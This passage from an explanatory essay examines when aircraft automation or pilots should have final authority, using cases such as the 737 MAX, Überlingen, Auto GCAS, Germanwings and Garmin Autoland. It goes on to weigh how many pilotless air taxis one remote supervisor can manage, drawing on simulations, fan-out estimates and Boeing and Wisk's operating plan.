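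The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing had by then described the fault and the remedy. They cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the hand wheel. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The European Cockpit Association's concept paper cites these accidents as a warning about automation that sidelines pilots' judgement and denies them information. That is a fair reading, but the accidents also show that a right to override is not enough, because the Lion Air crew lacked information and the Ethiopian crew lacked a usable means of control. A developer of pilotless aircraft would draw a different lesson, that no system with so much power should depend on a single sensor. Boeing's eventual repair addressed both concerns. MCAS now compares two sensors and acts only once for each high reading, and the pilot can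 always overcome it by pulling on the column.

Boeing had also assumed that crews would recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the tail within seconds. After the accidents, regulators asked the industry's standards committees to deal with such assumptions. In the 2025 NASA paper *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues found that manufacturers still had no agreed best practice for checking whether crews would respond to a failure as predicted in a safety assessment.

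### Collision-avoidance commands and Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance computer called TCAS, which signals the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies to work out whether any of them is on course to come too close. If one is, TCAS issues an order to climb, descend or change the rate of climb, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Pilots usually carry out the order by hand, so they can refuse it.

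On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller, working alone and covering two radar screens, told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later its TCAS ordered a climb, while TCAS on the 757 ordered a descent. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the order to climb, but the crew followed the controller. The 757's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

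The accident happened because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller instead of TCAS, whose orders would have kept the two aircraft apart. The crew had received opposite orders from two apparently legitimate authorities, and the written guidance on which to obey was unclear. The controller did not know what TCAS had ordered. TCAS now clearly takes precedence when it conflicts with air traffic control, according to OPSGROUP, a membership group for people who run international flights. The international rule lets pilots depart from a TCAS order only if following it would endanger the aircraft.

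Even so, pilots often fail to follow the orders. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, studied a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of Europe. According to the trade publication FlightGlobal, after eight seconds crews had responded correctly to only 38% of first orders. They had not followed nearly 24%, and had manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 33% of cases. Crews never responded correctly to more than 30% of orders to climb or descend, however long the order lasted. About half of the pilots did not climb or descend fast enough, although Eurocontrol had allowed a generous margin.

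Eurocontrol said it was not well placed to judge whether these responses had made flying less safe. Many of the aircraft might have missed each other anyway, and radar does not show whether a pilot could see the other aircraft. But seeing it is of limited use, because its crew has received a matching order, and a pilot who manoeuvres opposite to their own order may fly into its path.

IFALPA and IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint notice from the world federations of pilots and controllers, called the trend "alarming" and urged crews to respond correctly and promptly. IATA, the airlines' trade association, also instructs crews to respond immediately. So the pilots' federation, which insists on ultimate human authority, accepts that its members should nearly always follow this machine's orders. These positions are compatible, since a pilot can have the power to refuse an order and a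 duty not to use it. But if pilots should almost never refuse, it is reasonable to ask whether the computer should fly the manoeuvre itself.

Airbus has developed a function that helps crews to follow the orders. If the autopilot is on, it flies the manoeuvre, and pilots who disagree can overrule it by disconnecting it. Because the pilots no longer have to start the manoeuvre themselves, a slow or confused crew is more likely to end up doing the right thing.

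### Ground-collision avoidance and Germanwings

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, lost their sense of which way is up, or fixed their attention on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. To prevent them, the company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the US Air Force. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment when it can still prevent a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to approve this, but can override it.

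Air Combat Command, which runs most of the US Air Force's fighters, required the system to activate only when needed to prevent a collision. By that last moment, a conscious pilot who knows where the ground is will normally have pulled up already, so nearly every pilot the system overrules needs help.

By November 2025 the system had saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025). Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots saved in the F-16s. In one of those F-16s, a student passed out during a hard turn and woke up while the system was recovering the aircraft.

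The F-22 total depends on what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents. In 2020 a disoriented pilot over Alaska had rolled to 135 degrees, which is partly upside down, and was diving at about 600 miles an hour when the system took over. It finished the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground. In 2021 it pulled another F-22 out of a dive towards the Pacific, but in 2016 it only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered the aircraft by hand. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three incidents, while Lockheed Martin counted only the Alaskan one. A full account would also have to include any harm from needless activations, which neither total does.

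The US Navy's Super Hornets have had a system that warns of an impending collision with the ground but leaves the recovery to the pilot. A warning is useless to a pilot who has passed out, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) noted. The Navy has since decided to install a version that recovers the aircraft automatically, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

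Germanwings Flight 9525 is a harder case, because its copilot was conscious and meant to crash. On March 24, 2015, he waited for the captain to leave the cockpit of the Airbus A320, locked the door, and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The autopilot followed that setting for about ten minutes, descending toward the French Alps, while the captain tried to break down the door and air traffic controllers called repeatedly without an answer. The crash killed all 150 people on board.

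The cockpit door also raised the question of who should have final authority. Crew members outside could enter an emergency code to open it, but the pilot inside could block the code, so that hijackers who learned it could not get in. This design worked well against attackers outside, but because it gave the last word to whoever was in the cockpit, the results were disastrous when the attacker was already there.

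The Auto GCAS fitted to fighters might not have saved the flight, because the copilot could have overridden it. Only a system that he could not cancel would have reliably stopped him. Such a system could also stop a pilot who had a good reason to fly towards the ground. For example, it might have interfered with Sullenberger's landing if it had treated the Hudson as terrain to avoid.

Suppose a pilot deliberately crashes one flight in every 100 million. A system that always prevented this would still make flying more dangerous if its own errors caused more than one fatal crash in every 100 million flights. Regulators would find it very difficult to prove that a new system was that reliable. A second person in the cockpit is a cheaper protection, which many airlines required after the crash, but it would not help in an air taxi with a single pilot.

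### The first emergency autoland

Garmin, an American maker of cockpit electronics, sells a system called Autoland for small aircraft. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot does not touch anything for a certain time or if the cabin loses pressure. It picks an airport, flies there, broadcasts its intentions by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot can cancel it and take back the controls.

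AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes the system's first use in a real emergency, on December 20, 2025. Two pilots were flying a twin-engine King Air from Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. They put on their oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew a wide circle to line up with the runway, and landed the plane safely.

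Neither pilot was incapacitated. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and did not know why the pressure had failed. The operator's chief executive said they had used their emergency authority to leave the system on while they monitored it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. So in the first emergency autoland, the pilots exercised their final authority by choosing not to intervene.

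Meanwhile the system was broadcasting that the pilot was incapacitated. One of the pilots had managed a few calls on the emergency frequency about the loss of pressure, but the tower controller believed the aircraft had no working radio. The airport closed to other traffic. This did no serious harm, and clearing the runway was sensible anyway, but the controller misunderstood who was in control. The operator also described the system as "all-or-nothing". The pilots could accept the whole automatic flight or cancel it, with little in between. A better system might let a conscious pilot choose a different airport or correct the message without taking over the flying.

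More than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency. That one success is consistent with a failure rate near zero, but also with a rate of one in three. Even a system that failed in a third of emergencies would be far better than nothing for a passenger who can't fly and whose pilot has collapsed.

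### Counting the cost of each mistake

Whether pilots should have the last word depends partly on how often they would be right and how bad each kind of mistake is. In an example with invented figures, the machine is right in 900 of 1,000 disagreements and the pilot is right in the other 100.

If the pilot always wins, there are 900 mistaken overrides. Suppose that 2% of these are fatal, because most only cause a delay or an unnecessary manoeuvre:

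900 × 0.02 = 18 accidents

If the machine always wins, there are 100 machine errors that nobody corrects. Suppose that half of these are fatal:

100 × 0.5 = 50 accidents

The pilot should have the last word in this example, despite being wrong nine times out of ten. Changing any one of the three assumptions can reverse the answer:

| What changes | Machine is right | Mistaken overrides that are fatal | Uncorrected machine errors that are fatal | Accidents if the pilot always wins | Accidents if the machine always wins |
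|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 in 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 18 | 50 |
| The machine is more accurate | 980 in 1,000 | 2% | 50% | about 20 | 10 |
| Mistaken overrides are more dangerous | 900 in 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 90 | 50 |
| Machine errors are less dangerous | 900 in 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 18 | 10 |

To put this as a rule, let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the machine is right, *h* the chance that a mistaken human override is fatal, and *m* the chance that an uncorrected machine error is fatal. Giving the pilot the last word is safer if:

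*p* × *h* < (1 − *p*) × *m*

With the original values of *h* and *m*, the machine should have the last word only if it is right in at least 962 of the 1,000 disagreements.

A machine that performs correctly on 99.99% of flights could still be wrong in a large share of its disagreements with pilots, because a pilot is especially likely to object when a sensor has failed and the machine is doing something strange. A manufacturer therefore can't settle who should have the last word by citing the machine's overall reliability. The designers of Auto GCAS avoided this problem by delaying its action until almost anyone who disagreed with it would be wrong.

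The example also assumes that a pilot who is right always saves the aircraft. The 737 MAX crews were right to try to raise the nose, but they still crashed. If pilots who correctly override the machine succeed in only 30 of 100 cases, the other 70 errors remain uncorrected, and half of them are fatal. That adds 35 accidents to the original 18, making 53, so the machine should have the last word. The break-even success rate is 36%. An override that pilots can't use in time weakens the case for human authority, although improving the override may be better than removing it.

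### Deciding situation by situation

Authority should go to whichever side's mistakes would do less harm overall, and this can change from one moment to the next. Suppose an air taxi's battery is low and its computer selects the nearest landing pad, but the pilot wants to go to a farther one because of smoke near the first. Suppose also that the computer is right in 90% of such disagreements, and that wrongly landing near the smoke is fatal 5% of the time. With 15 minutes of power left, flying on unnecessarily might be fatal once in 1,000 times, so 1,000 disagreements would lead to about one fatal accident if the pilot decides and five if the computer does. With two minutes left, flying on unnecessarily might be fatal 20% of the time, which would mean 180 fatal accidents if the pilot decides and still five if the computer does.

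The same reasoning supports letting a computer start a ground-collision recovery, since an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm and an unconscious pilot can't start one. It also supports letting the pilot choose a diversion airport when there is plenty of time, because the pilot may know things the computer doesn't. Pilots should nearly always follow TCAS, because mistakenly refusing its instructions can undo the other crew's evasive action.

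But somebody has to recognise which situation the aircraft is in. The computers on the Qantas A330 followed a sensible rule for an aircraft about to stall when the aircraft was flying normally. If authority over the air taxi passed to the computer when two minutes of power remained, a faulty battery gauge could trigger the transfer far too early. The pilot might also not notice the transfer. Rules about authority therefore need to be few and simple enough to remember under stress, as the rule about TCAS is.

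Pilots' associations could accept the arithmetic and still object that designers can't calculate the harm from situations they have never thought of. Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major incidents in which pilots had prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and more than 45% of those malfunctions had no checklist or set procedure, so crews faced a malfunction without written instructions in about a quarter of the incidents. The review selected incidents that pilots had rescued, so it can't show how often pilots make such situations worse, but it does show that unplanned rescues happen on more than a few famous flights.

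This gives a reason to let pilots override by default, and to make exceptions where good evidence shows that a particular machine does better in a particular situation. This principle is weaker than the one the associations defend, because it allows exceptions. It also gives a developer no reason to put a pilot on board unless that pilot could actually use the override.

### New divisions of control

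Embraer's automatic take-off system will test how regulators treat one of these exceptions on an airliner. The system raises the nose when the aircraft reaches the right speed, which pilots now do by hand, and controls the first part of the climb. According to AVweb's *Embraer Automatic Takeoff System Nears Certification*, Embraer expects it to reduce the pilots' workload and the runway length needed, and the crew will still supervise and intervene if needed. Air Data News' *Embraer nears certification of world's first automatic takeoff system* reported in August 2026 that Brazil's regulator expected to approve it in September or October.

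The FAA proposed its own conditions on October 27. Daleo (2026) explains in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* that the agency needed new criteria because the existing rules were written for take-offs flown by hand. The system would have to keep take-off distances within strict limits, including after an engine failure, and allow for variations in the speed at which the nose comes up. It would also have to avoid giving the aircraft unsafe flying characteristics.

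These conditions deal mainly with how well the machine performs, but the crew must also be able to intervene safely. If an airline uses the system to take off from a shorter runway, a pilot who takes over just as the nose should rise may need more runway than there is. The override would still work, but using it would be more dangerous than on a longer runway. Manufacturers should therefore test late takeovers as well as uninterrupted automatic take-offs.

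Pilots of eVTOLs will have even less scope to take over. Neogi and colleagues write that all currently proposed eVTOL designs use indirect flight controls, in which the pilot asks for a movement and computers work out how to produce it. In one simplified scheme, called EZ Fly, the pilot commands a rate of climb, a rate of turn and a change of speed, and software adjusts the propellers and control surfaces. The computers work this way throughout the flight, without any particular trigger. The pilot can't switch to controlling each propeller by hand, and no person could coordinate eight of them quickly enough.

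These controls could make an eVTOL much easier to fly, but they have no record in passenger service to judge them by. They also limit what a pilot can do in an emergency. If the software controlling the rotors of an eight-rotor eVTOL failed catastrophically, Neogi and colleagues write, "it is unclear what, if anything, a pilot may be able to do". A pilot who had authority over the aircraft's direction and speed while the software worked might have no way to keep it in the air after such a failure.

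Earlier NASA studies found that eVTOLs could also be hard to control while slowing to a hover, as they move from flight on the wing to flight on the rotors, so engineers proposed an automatic hover mode. The mode could engage by itself below a certain speed, slow the aircraft at a set rate, or bring it to a stop above a chosen point. These versions give the pilot different amounts of warning and different chances to intervene. A mode that engages by itself seems particularly likely to surprise a pilot, because airline pilots often miss automatic mode changes.

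Neogi and colleagues describe a general problem with such arrangements. The machine has authority to act, but the pilot remains responsible for the result and so has to monitor the machine, which takes time and information. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University simulated this with a delivery service in which small drones made 60 flights in a day and one drone had a weak battery. They tried several ways of dividing up the monitoring, and none detected the battery problem perfectly. When the workload rose, the simulated workers and machines delayed their checks until it was too late. The simulation can't show how often real people would do the same.

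Another project in the NASA programme developed an automated co-pilot that learned how much disagreement between position sensors a pilot would tolerate during landing. It used this to help decide when to disable a sensor that seemed faulty. In training with scripted responses, its preferences settled after about 35 trials, but the final thresholds could depend on the starting values. A pilot's past reactions would influence such a system's decisions, perhaps without the pilot realising it. This would be an odd form of human authority, and hard to reconcile with the associations' demand that a pilot start every action.

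Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined 101 interactions between controllers, human or automatic, in aerospace systems. In this sample, which was not representative, systems not yet in service tended to have more complicated arrangements, such as authority that two controllers share or pass back and forth. The researchers also developed a method for finding dangerous combinations of commands before an aircraft flies, by checking for gaps, where nobody has authority, and overlaps, where more than one controller does. There was an overlap at Überlingen, where an air traffic controller and a computer both gave orders to the same crew.

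Neogi and colleagues expect eVTOLs to keep relying on people to handle unforeseen events for some time. They also warn that safety assessors may not be able to count on the pilot to correct a fault if the pilot has too little time, does not understand the situation, or has lost the necessary skill. The manufacturer then has to make the fault rarer or design the aircraft to survive it.

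## One supervisor for several aircraft

Companies that build pilotless air taxis want one supervisor to look after several aircraft at once, so each flight would get only part of the supervisor's attention. Wisk plans to start with up to three aircraft per supervisor and expects the number to rise later.

Some small drones already fly this way. By November 2024, five American operators had certificates for package deliveries in which a team of pilots supervises a larger number of drones (Saephan and Sadler, 2025, *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*). The trade magazine Uncrewed Systems reports that most experimental flights of this kind take place around Dallas, in special airspace where pilots don't routinely deal with air traffic control. A delivery drone in trouble can also land early without putting passengers at risk. Air taxis will carry people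 through busier airspace, so the drones' record is weak evidence of how many air taxis one person could supervise.

### Why companies want fewer people than aircraft

An air taxi company has to pay a pilot on board, and the pilot takes up a seat. Moving that person to the ground frees the seat, but the company still pays one salary per aircraft unless the person can supervise more than one. Annie Cheng, a programme manager at Wisk, told Brinkmann, a reporter for the magazine Aerospace America, that not needing a pilot for each aircraft "lowers the operating costs". Wisk considers a ratio of one supervisor to three aircraft essential to making air taxis affordable, according to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026).

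The saving depends on how many aircraft each supervisor handles. As an invented example, suppose a pilot or supervisor costs $100 an hour, the other costs of flying the aircraft are $400 an hour, and the aircraft has five seats.

| Arrangement | Cost of the person, per aircraft per hour | Total cost per hour | Person's share of the cost | Seats to sell | Cost per seat per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
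| Pilot on board | $100 | $500 | 20% | 4 | $125 |
| One supervisor for one aircraft | $100 | $500 | 20% | 5 | $100 |
| One supervisor for three aircraft | $33 | $433 | 8% | 5 | $87 |
| One supervisor for ten aircraft | $10 | $410 | 2% | 5 | $82 |

Moving the pilot to the ground frees a fifth seat, which cuts the cost per seat by $25. Going from one aircraft per supervisor to three cuts it by another $13, and going from three to ten cuts it by less than $5. On these figures, a company has a strong financial reason to reach three aircraft per supervisor and a much weaker one to reach ten. But if the fifth seat usually flies empty, moving the pilot saves nothing by itself, and the whole saving depends on how many aircraft each supervisor handles.

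The example leaves out some costs of doing without a pilot, such as ground stations, radio links and extra sensors. It also leaves out a benefit, because a supervisor could watch another aircraft while the battery charges, whereas a pilot on board is paid to wait.

Companies also worry about finding enough pilots. Ryan (2026) reported in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* that NASA is studying remote supervision as one response to operating costs, a limited supply of pilots and growing demand for air cargo. *NASA's pathfinding project works to integrate autonomous air vehicles* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025) also cites pilot shortages, along with forecasts that the US cargo fleet will grow significantly through 2044.

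Putting pilots on the ground doesn't reduce the number a company needs unless each pilot supervises several aircraft. With 300 aircraft in the air, a company needs 300 people on duty if each supervises one, 100 if each supervises three and 30 if each supervises ten. Ground jobs might attract people who would rather sleep at home than in hotels. But if regulators require supervisors to be qualified pilots, air taxi companies will compete with airlines for the same people.

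### Who decides what in Boeing and Wisk's plan

The most detailed public plan for such a service is Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), which Boeing wrote with Wisk, a company it owned at the time. The plan is for 2028 to 2032. The air taxis would carry four to six passengers on flights of half an hour or less, along fixed routes that keep them away from most other traffic.

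A flight begins with the fleet manager, who does the job of an airline's dispatcher. The fleet manager uses software to turn forecasts of demand into a schedule and to plan each flight's route, timing, battery use and alternative landing sites, then sends the flight plan to air traffic control and reserves a landing slot.

Shortly before departure, a supervisor reviews the plan and accepts or rejects it. Accepting it makes the supervisor legally responsible for the flight and the final authority over any later change. Ground staff inspect the aircraft and check its weight and balance, since the supervisor can't walk around it. The supervisor then gets clearance from air traffic control and sends a signal authorising take-off, and the aircraft takes off by itself within an agreed period.

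In the air, the aircraft follows the plan while the supervisor monitors it. If there is a hazard ahead, the supervisor can choose another path from a set of stored routes. If a controller asks for a particular turn or climb, the supervisor can enter a new heading or altitude, much as an airline pilot does with an autopilot. This is close to remote piloting and takes more attention than approving a plan. Boeing expects such requests to be rare and suggests that supervisors might oversee fewer aircraft while handling them.

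The fleet manager can't redirect an aircraft in flight without its supervisor's approval. If bad weather closes part of the network, for example, the fleet manager works out new plans for the affected flights, and each supervisor decides whether to accept the changes for their own aircraft.

| Decision | Who or what makes it | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which flights to schedule | Fleet manager | Reject the plan for a flight |
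| Whether to change the route | Supervisor | Choose or approve the change |
| How to keep the aircraft stable | Aircraft | Nothing |
| How to avoid a collision with another aircraft | Aircraft | Intervene, but the aircraft doesn't wait for approval |
| Whether to divert after a failure or because the battery is low | Usually the aircraft | Override the diversion while the radio link works |
| What to do after losing the radio link | Aircraft | Nothing until the link returns |

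Boeing calls the automatic control of stability "human over the loop", meaning that nobody can intervene. The AIA uses the same phrase for a person who monitors passively and can act when alerted. A regulator who read both documents without checking the definitions could easily misunderstand whether the supervisor can intervene.

Boeing treats three aircraft per supervisor as the maximum. The actual number could be one or two, depending on the operator, the regulator and studies of how well people cope. Boeing also accepts that supervising several aircraft must be proven at least as safe as existing piloted flights before it enters service.

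### What happens when the radio link fails

If the radio link between the supervisor and the aircraft drops, Boeing's procedure is:

1. The aircraft tries to reconnect while continuing along the route that air traffic control last approved.
2. If it can't reconnect, its transponder broadcasts the code 7400, which tells controllers that a pilotless aircraft has lost its link.
3. The supervisor contacts air traffic control by another means, checks that the aircraft is broadcasting the code, and confirms that it is following its lost-link procedure.
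4. Controllers start their own lost-link procedure, and the managers of landing sites along the route help to ensure that the aircraft has somewhere to land early.
5. The aircraft completes the flight and lands. If something else goes wrong on the way, it follows an emergency procedure stored on board.

With this procedure, everyone knows where the aircraft is going, but the stored plan can become out of date. For example, if a vehicle breaks down on the landing pad after the link has failed, the pad's manager can phone the supervisor, but the supervisor can't warn the aircraft. The aircraft's own sensors then have to detect the vehicle.

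A lost link could also interrupt the supervisor's conversation with the controller. Where controllers still rely on ordinary radio, Boeing plans to send the supervisor's voice over the link to the aircraft, which would transmit it to the controller. The supervisor therefore needs a phone or another backup. If a fault in the radio network cuts off three of the supervisor's aircraft at once, the supervisor has to explain the situation of all three to the controllers.

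Boeing assumes that the aircraft will be able to finish a flight safely without its link to the supervisor, even after a failure in its motors, battery or satellite navigation. An aircraft that can do this rarely needs a supervisor to keep it safe. Otherwise, a passenger could die if the link and one of those systems failed at the same time.

### The fan-out estimate

Researchers who study teams of robots use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can handle. For aircraft, it is roughly:

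number of aircraft = (time an aircraft can go without attention ÷ time it then needs) + 1

If an aircraft can fly for nine minutes without help and then needs one minute of attention, the estimate is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. The supervisor spends a minute on each of ten aircraft and gets back to the first one just as it needs help again.

The estimate works only if the aircraft take turns. Each aircraft in the example needs attention 10% of the time. If these needs arise independently, the chance that at least two out of three aircraft need attention at a given moment is:

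3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

For ten aircraft, it is easier to start from 1 and subtract the chances that none or exactly one of them needs attention:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.26, or 26%

In an eight-hour shift, that is about 13 minutes of competing demands with three aircraft and more than two hours with ten.

The odds are worse for a passenger whose own aircraft needs help. The chance that at least one of the supervisor's other aircraft needs help at the same time is 19% if the supervisor oversees three aircraft in total, and 61% if the supervisor oversees ten.

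Even these figures are too optimistic, because problems often affect several aircraft together. If each aircraft needed attention independently, all ten would need it at once only one ten-billionth of the time, but thunderstorms that affect the whole group 1% of the time would raise that to at least 1%. Boeing's fixed routes make flights more predictable, but aircraft that follow one another along the same route will meet the same weather.

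Suppose a storm closes a landing site, and the supervisor needs two minutes to check and approve each diversion. Diverting three aircraft would take six minutes, but diverting ten would take 20. By then, many of the flights would have been due to land.

### Experiments with several aircraft

Saephan and Sadler used a more realistic model, in which requests for attention form a queue. They based it on an experiment in which 12 licensed pilots each managed four or 12 simulated air taxis around San Francisco Bay. The pilots had to call controllers at set points along the route, for example to ask permission to enter an airport's airspace. With 12 aircraft, their workload ratings were near the top of the scale. Even with four, they often made mistakes, such as using the wrong call sign.

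Saephan and Sadler measured how long the calls took, then ran 1,000 simulated half-hours for each number of aircraft from four to 12. Some of their averages were:

| Aircraft | Share of time spent on calls | Average wait before a call starts | Longest queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds | 1.4 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds | 2.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds | 5.3 calls |

In one run with 12 aircraft, the simulated pilot had to talk for 11 and a half minutes without a break.

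Earlier research suggests that people supervising several machines do worse when they are busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. In this model, six to ten aircraft would keep them within that range. But the model covers only radio calls and assumes that people switch between calls instantly. A supervisor who spends two-thirds of a shift on the radio has only a third left to check batteries, weather and passengers, so the result is weak evidence that one person could supervise ten air taxis.

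A supervisor can also have too few aircraft. Boeing wants to eliminate most routine calls by agreeing procedures with controllers in advance. Each supervisor could then handle more aircraft, but one with only three might have too little to do and struggle to stay alert.

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured how much drone pilots knew about what their aircraft were doing. Six experienced pilots wore headsets that showed a miniature three-dimensional city, and supervised five, ten and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings in seven-minute sessions. The drones flew themselves, but the pilots had to deal with problems such as lost satellite navigation, and could take over one drone at a time. Three times per session, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening.

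| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | about 480 |

The pilots remained fairly well informed about the job as a whole, but their knowledge of the drones' condition dropped sharply between fleets of five and ten. Fifteen drones still covered far more points than five, so a company that measured only output would conclude that the largest fleet was the best. It would notice the loss of awareness only when something went wrong that the pilot needed to understand.

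Xu and colleagues had also calculated the fan-out beforehand. Each drone needed help about once every 263 seconds, for 24.8 seconds on average, so the fan-out was 263 ÷ 24.8 = 10.6. (The 263 seconds include the time spent helping, so the calculation doesn't need to add 1.) Each drone therefore needed attention a little over 9% of the time, close to the 10% in the example above. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper bound and regard five to ten drones as the practical range. Fan-out measures whether a person has enough time to deal with every drone, not whether they understand what each one is doing.

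Six pilots are too few to settle the question, and their scores varied a lot. Most of the professionals thought five drones was realistic for real flights, and one said ten would be "pushing it". Air taxis could be easier to supervise than these drones if they needed help less often, but mistakes would be more serious. A drone in the simulation could also hold its position while it waited for the pilot, whereas Boeing notes that eVTOLs have only a limited ability to hover or change route.

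Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology found a similar change between four aircraft and ten. The magazine Aerospace America reported in January 2026 that they ran simulations with several aircraft per supervisor and showed operators mock-up screens for ten. The operators said they could not monitor several aircraft at once and would need automation to handle routine work so they could deal with one problem at a time. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new kind of display. This evidence is mainly operators' comments on the screens, so it doesn't show that they would have failed with five or six aircraft.

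Michael Politowicz, one of the Langley researchers, was more optimistic in an earlier paper. In *Attentional Considerations in Advanced Air Mobility Operations* (2022), Sato, Politowicz and colleagues estimated that one person could manage about 10 to 15 aircraft. They warned that this was only an estimate, based on experiments with somewhat similar tasks. They assumed the person would set each aircraft's path but could not control the aircraft directly. Politowicz now says the number depends on what a company asks the operator to do, which would explain much of the disagreement between these studies.

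### The Wisk and NASA simulation

The most direct test of one person supervising three air taxis was a simulation that Wisk (2026) announced in July. It lasted four days, according to Brinkmann. Engineers linked Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to a full-scale simulator of an airport control tower at NASA's nearby Ames Research Center. The simulated air taxis flew under instrument flight rules between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, alongside ordinary traffic.

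Wisk provided the supervisors and NASA provided the air traffic controllers, who used their existing tools and procedures. Some of the flights were routine. In others, an aircraft had to abandon its approach and land elsewhere, and the supervisor sometimes had more than one emergency at a time. Simultaneous emergencies were worth testing because they are the main weakness of the fan-out estimate.

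The teams measured how quickly supervisors answered controllers, how long tasks waited, how much the supervisors knew about the situation, and how hard they were working. Supervisors rated their own workload on two scales. NASA's Task Load Index covers several kinds of strain, including mental effort and time pressure. The Bedford scale, which Xu and colleagues also used, measures spare mental capacity.

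Wisk said the simulation supported the feasibility of having one person supervise three aircraft, but its announcement gave no scores, response times or error counts. The company also declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights the teams had simulated at a time or in a day. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the supervisors handled the emergencies comfortably or barely coped.

The results would be much more useful if the same supervisors had also handled the same emergencies with one aircraft and with two, because the difference would show how much the third aircraft increased delays and mistakes. Wisk has not said whether it made this comparison. Four days of planned emergencies also cannot show how supervisors would respond after months in which nothing went wrong. Still, the simulation used live controllers and realistic routes, so a poor result would have been a serious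 warning about the plan.

### When a supervisor is no longer in control

Adding aircraft affects authority less than it affects the other four conditions for real control. Under Boeing's plan, a supervisor of three aircraft has the same right to override each one as a supervisor of a single aircraft. The means of control also stay the same as long as the radio links work.

Supervising several aircraft could even improve supervisors' competence, because they would deal with real problems more often. In the earlier example, a supervisor who watched ten flights a day had to act about once every four and a half years. With three aircraft and 30 flights a day, the supervisor would act about once every 18 months, and with ten aircraft, more than twice a year. This extra experience partly answers the worry that supervisors will lose their skills.

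Time and information are harder to preserve. If one problem affects every aircraft, the supervisor can help them all only if:

number of aircraft ≤ time each aircraft can safely wait ÷ time the supervisor needs for each

Suppose several aircraft need a decision at the same time. Each can wait five minutes, and the supervisor needs 90 seconds per decision. The supervisor can help three in time, but a fourth would wait too long. If each aircraft can wait only 30 seconds, the supervisor can't help even one in time.

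Making the aircraft more reliable increases the fan-out, because each one needs help less often, but it doesn't ease this limit, because it doesn't increase the time available once a problem has occurred. A company could therefore reasonably claim that one person can handle 20 aircraft on an ordinary day, even though that person would lose control of most of them in a storm.

There is no single limit on how many aircraft one person can control, because it also depends on how urgent the decision is. Stopping a landing, for example, is more urgent than diverting for a sick passenger. The experiments suggest that people start to lose track of individual aircraft somewhere between four and ten, but in the fastest emergencies they may lack real control even with only one aircraft.

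### Management by exception

Developers answer that a supervisor doesn't need to watch every aircraft closely. In this approach, called management by exception, the automation handles routine flying and foreseen failures, and alerts the supervisor only when a person is needed. According to Saephan and Sadler, a NASA working group has suggested that workload depends on the number of exceptions that need a person, rather than the number of aircraft itself.

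If each of ten aircraft needs the supervisor's attention only 1% of the time instead of 10%, the chance that at least two need it at once falls from 26% to 0.4%. Such overlaps would then be less frequent than with three aircraft that each need attention 10% of the time.

Boeing has designed its service to make exceptions rare. Before each flight leaves, air traffic control approves it from take-off to landing, and software alerts the supervisor if the aircraft falls too far behind schedule. Boeing chose automatic monitoring partly because "people are poor at simple monitoring functions". Bainbridge made much the same point in 1983.

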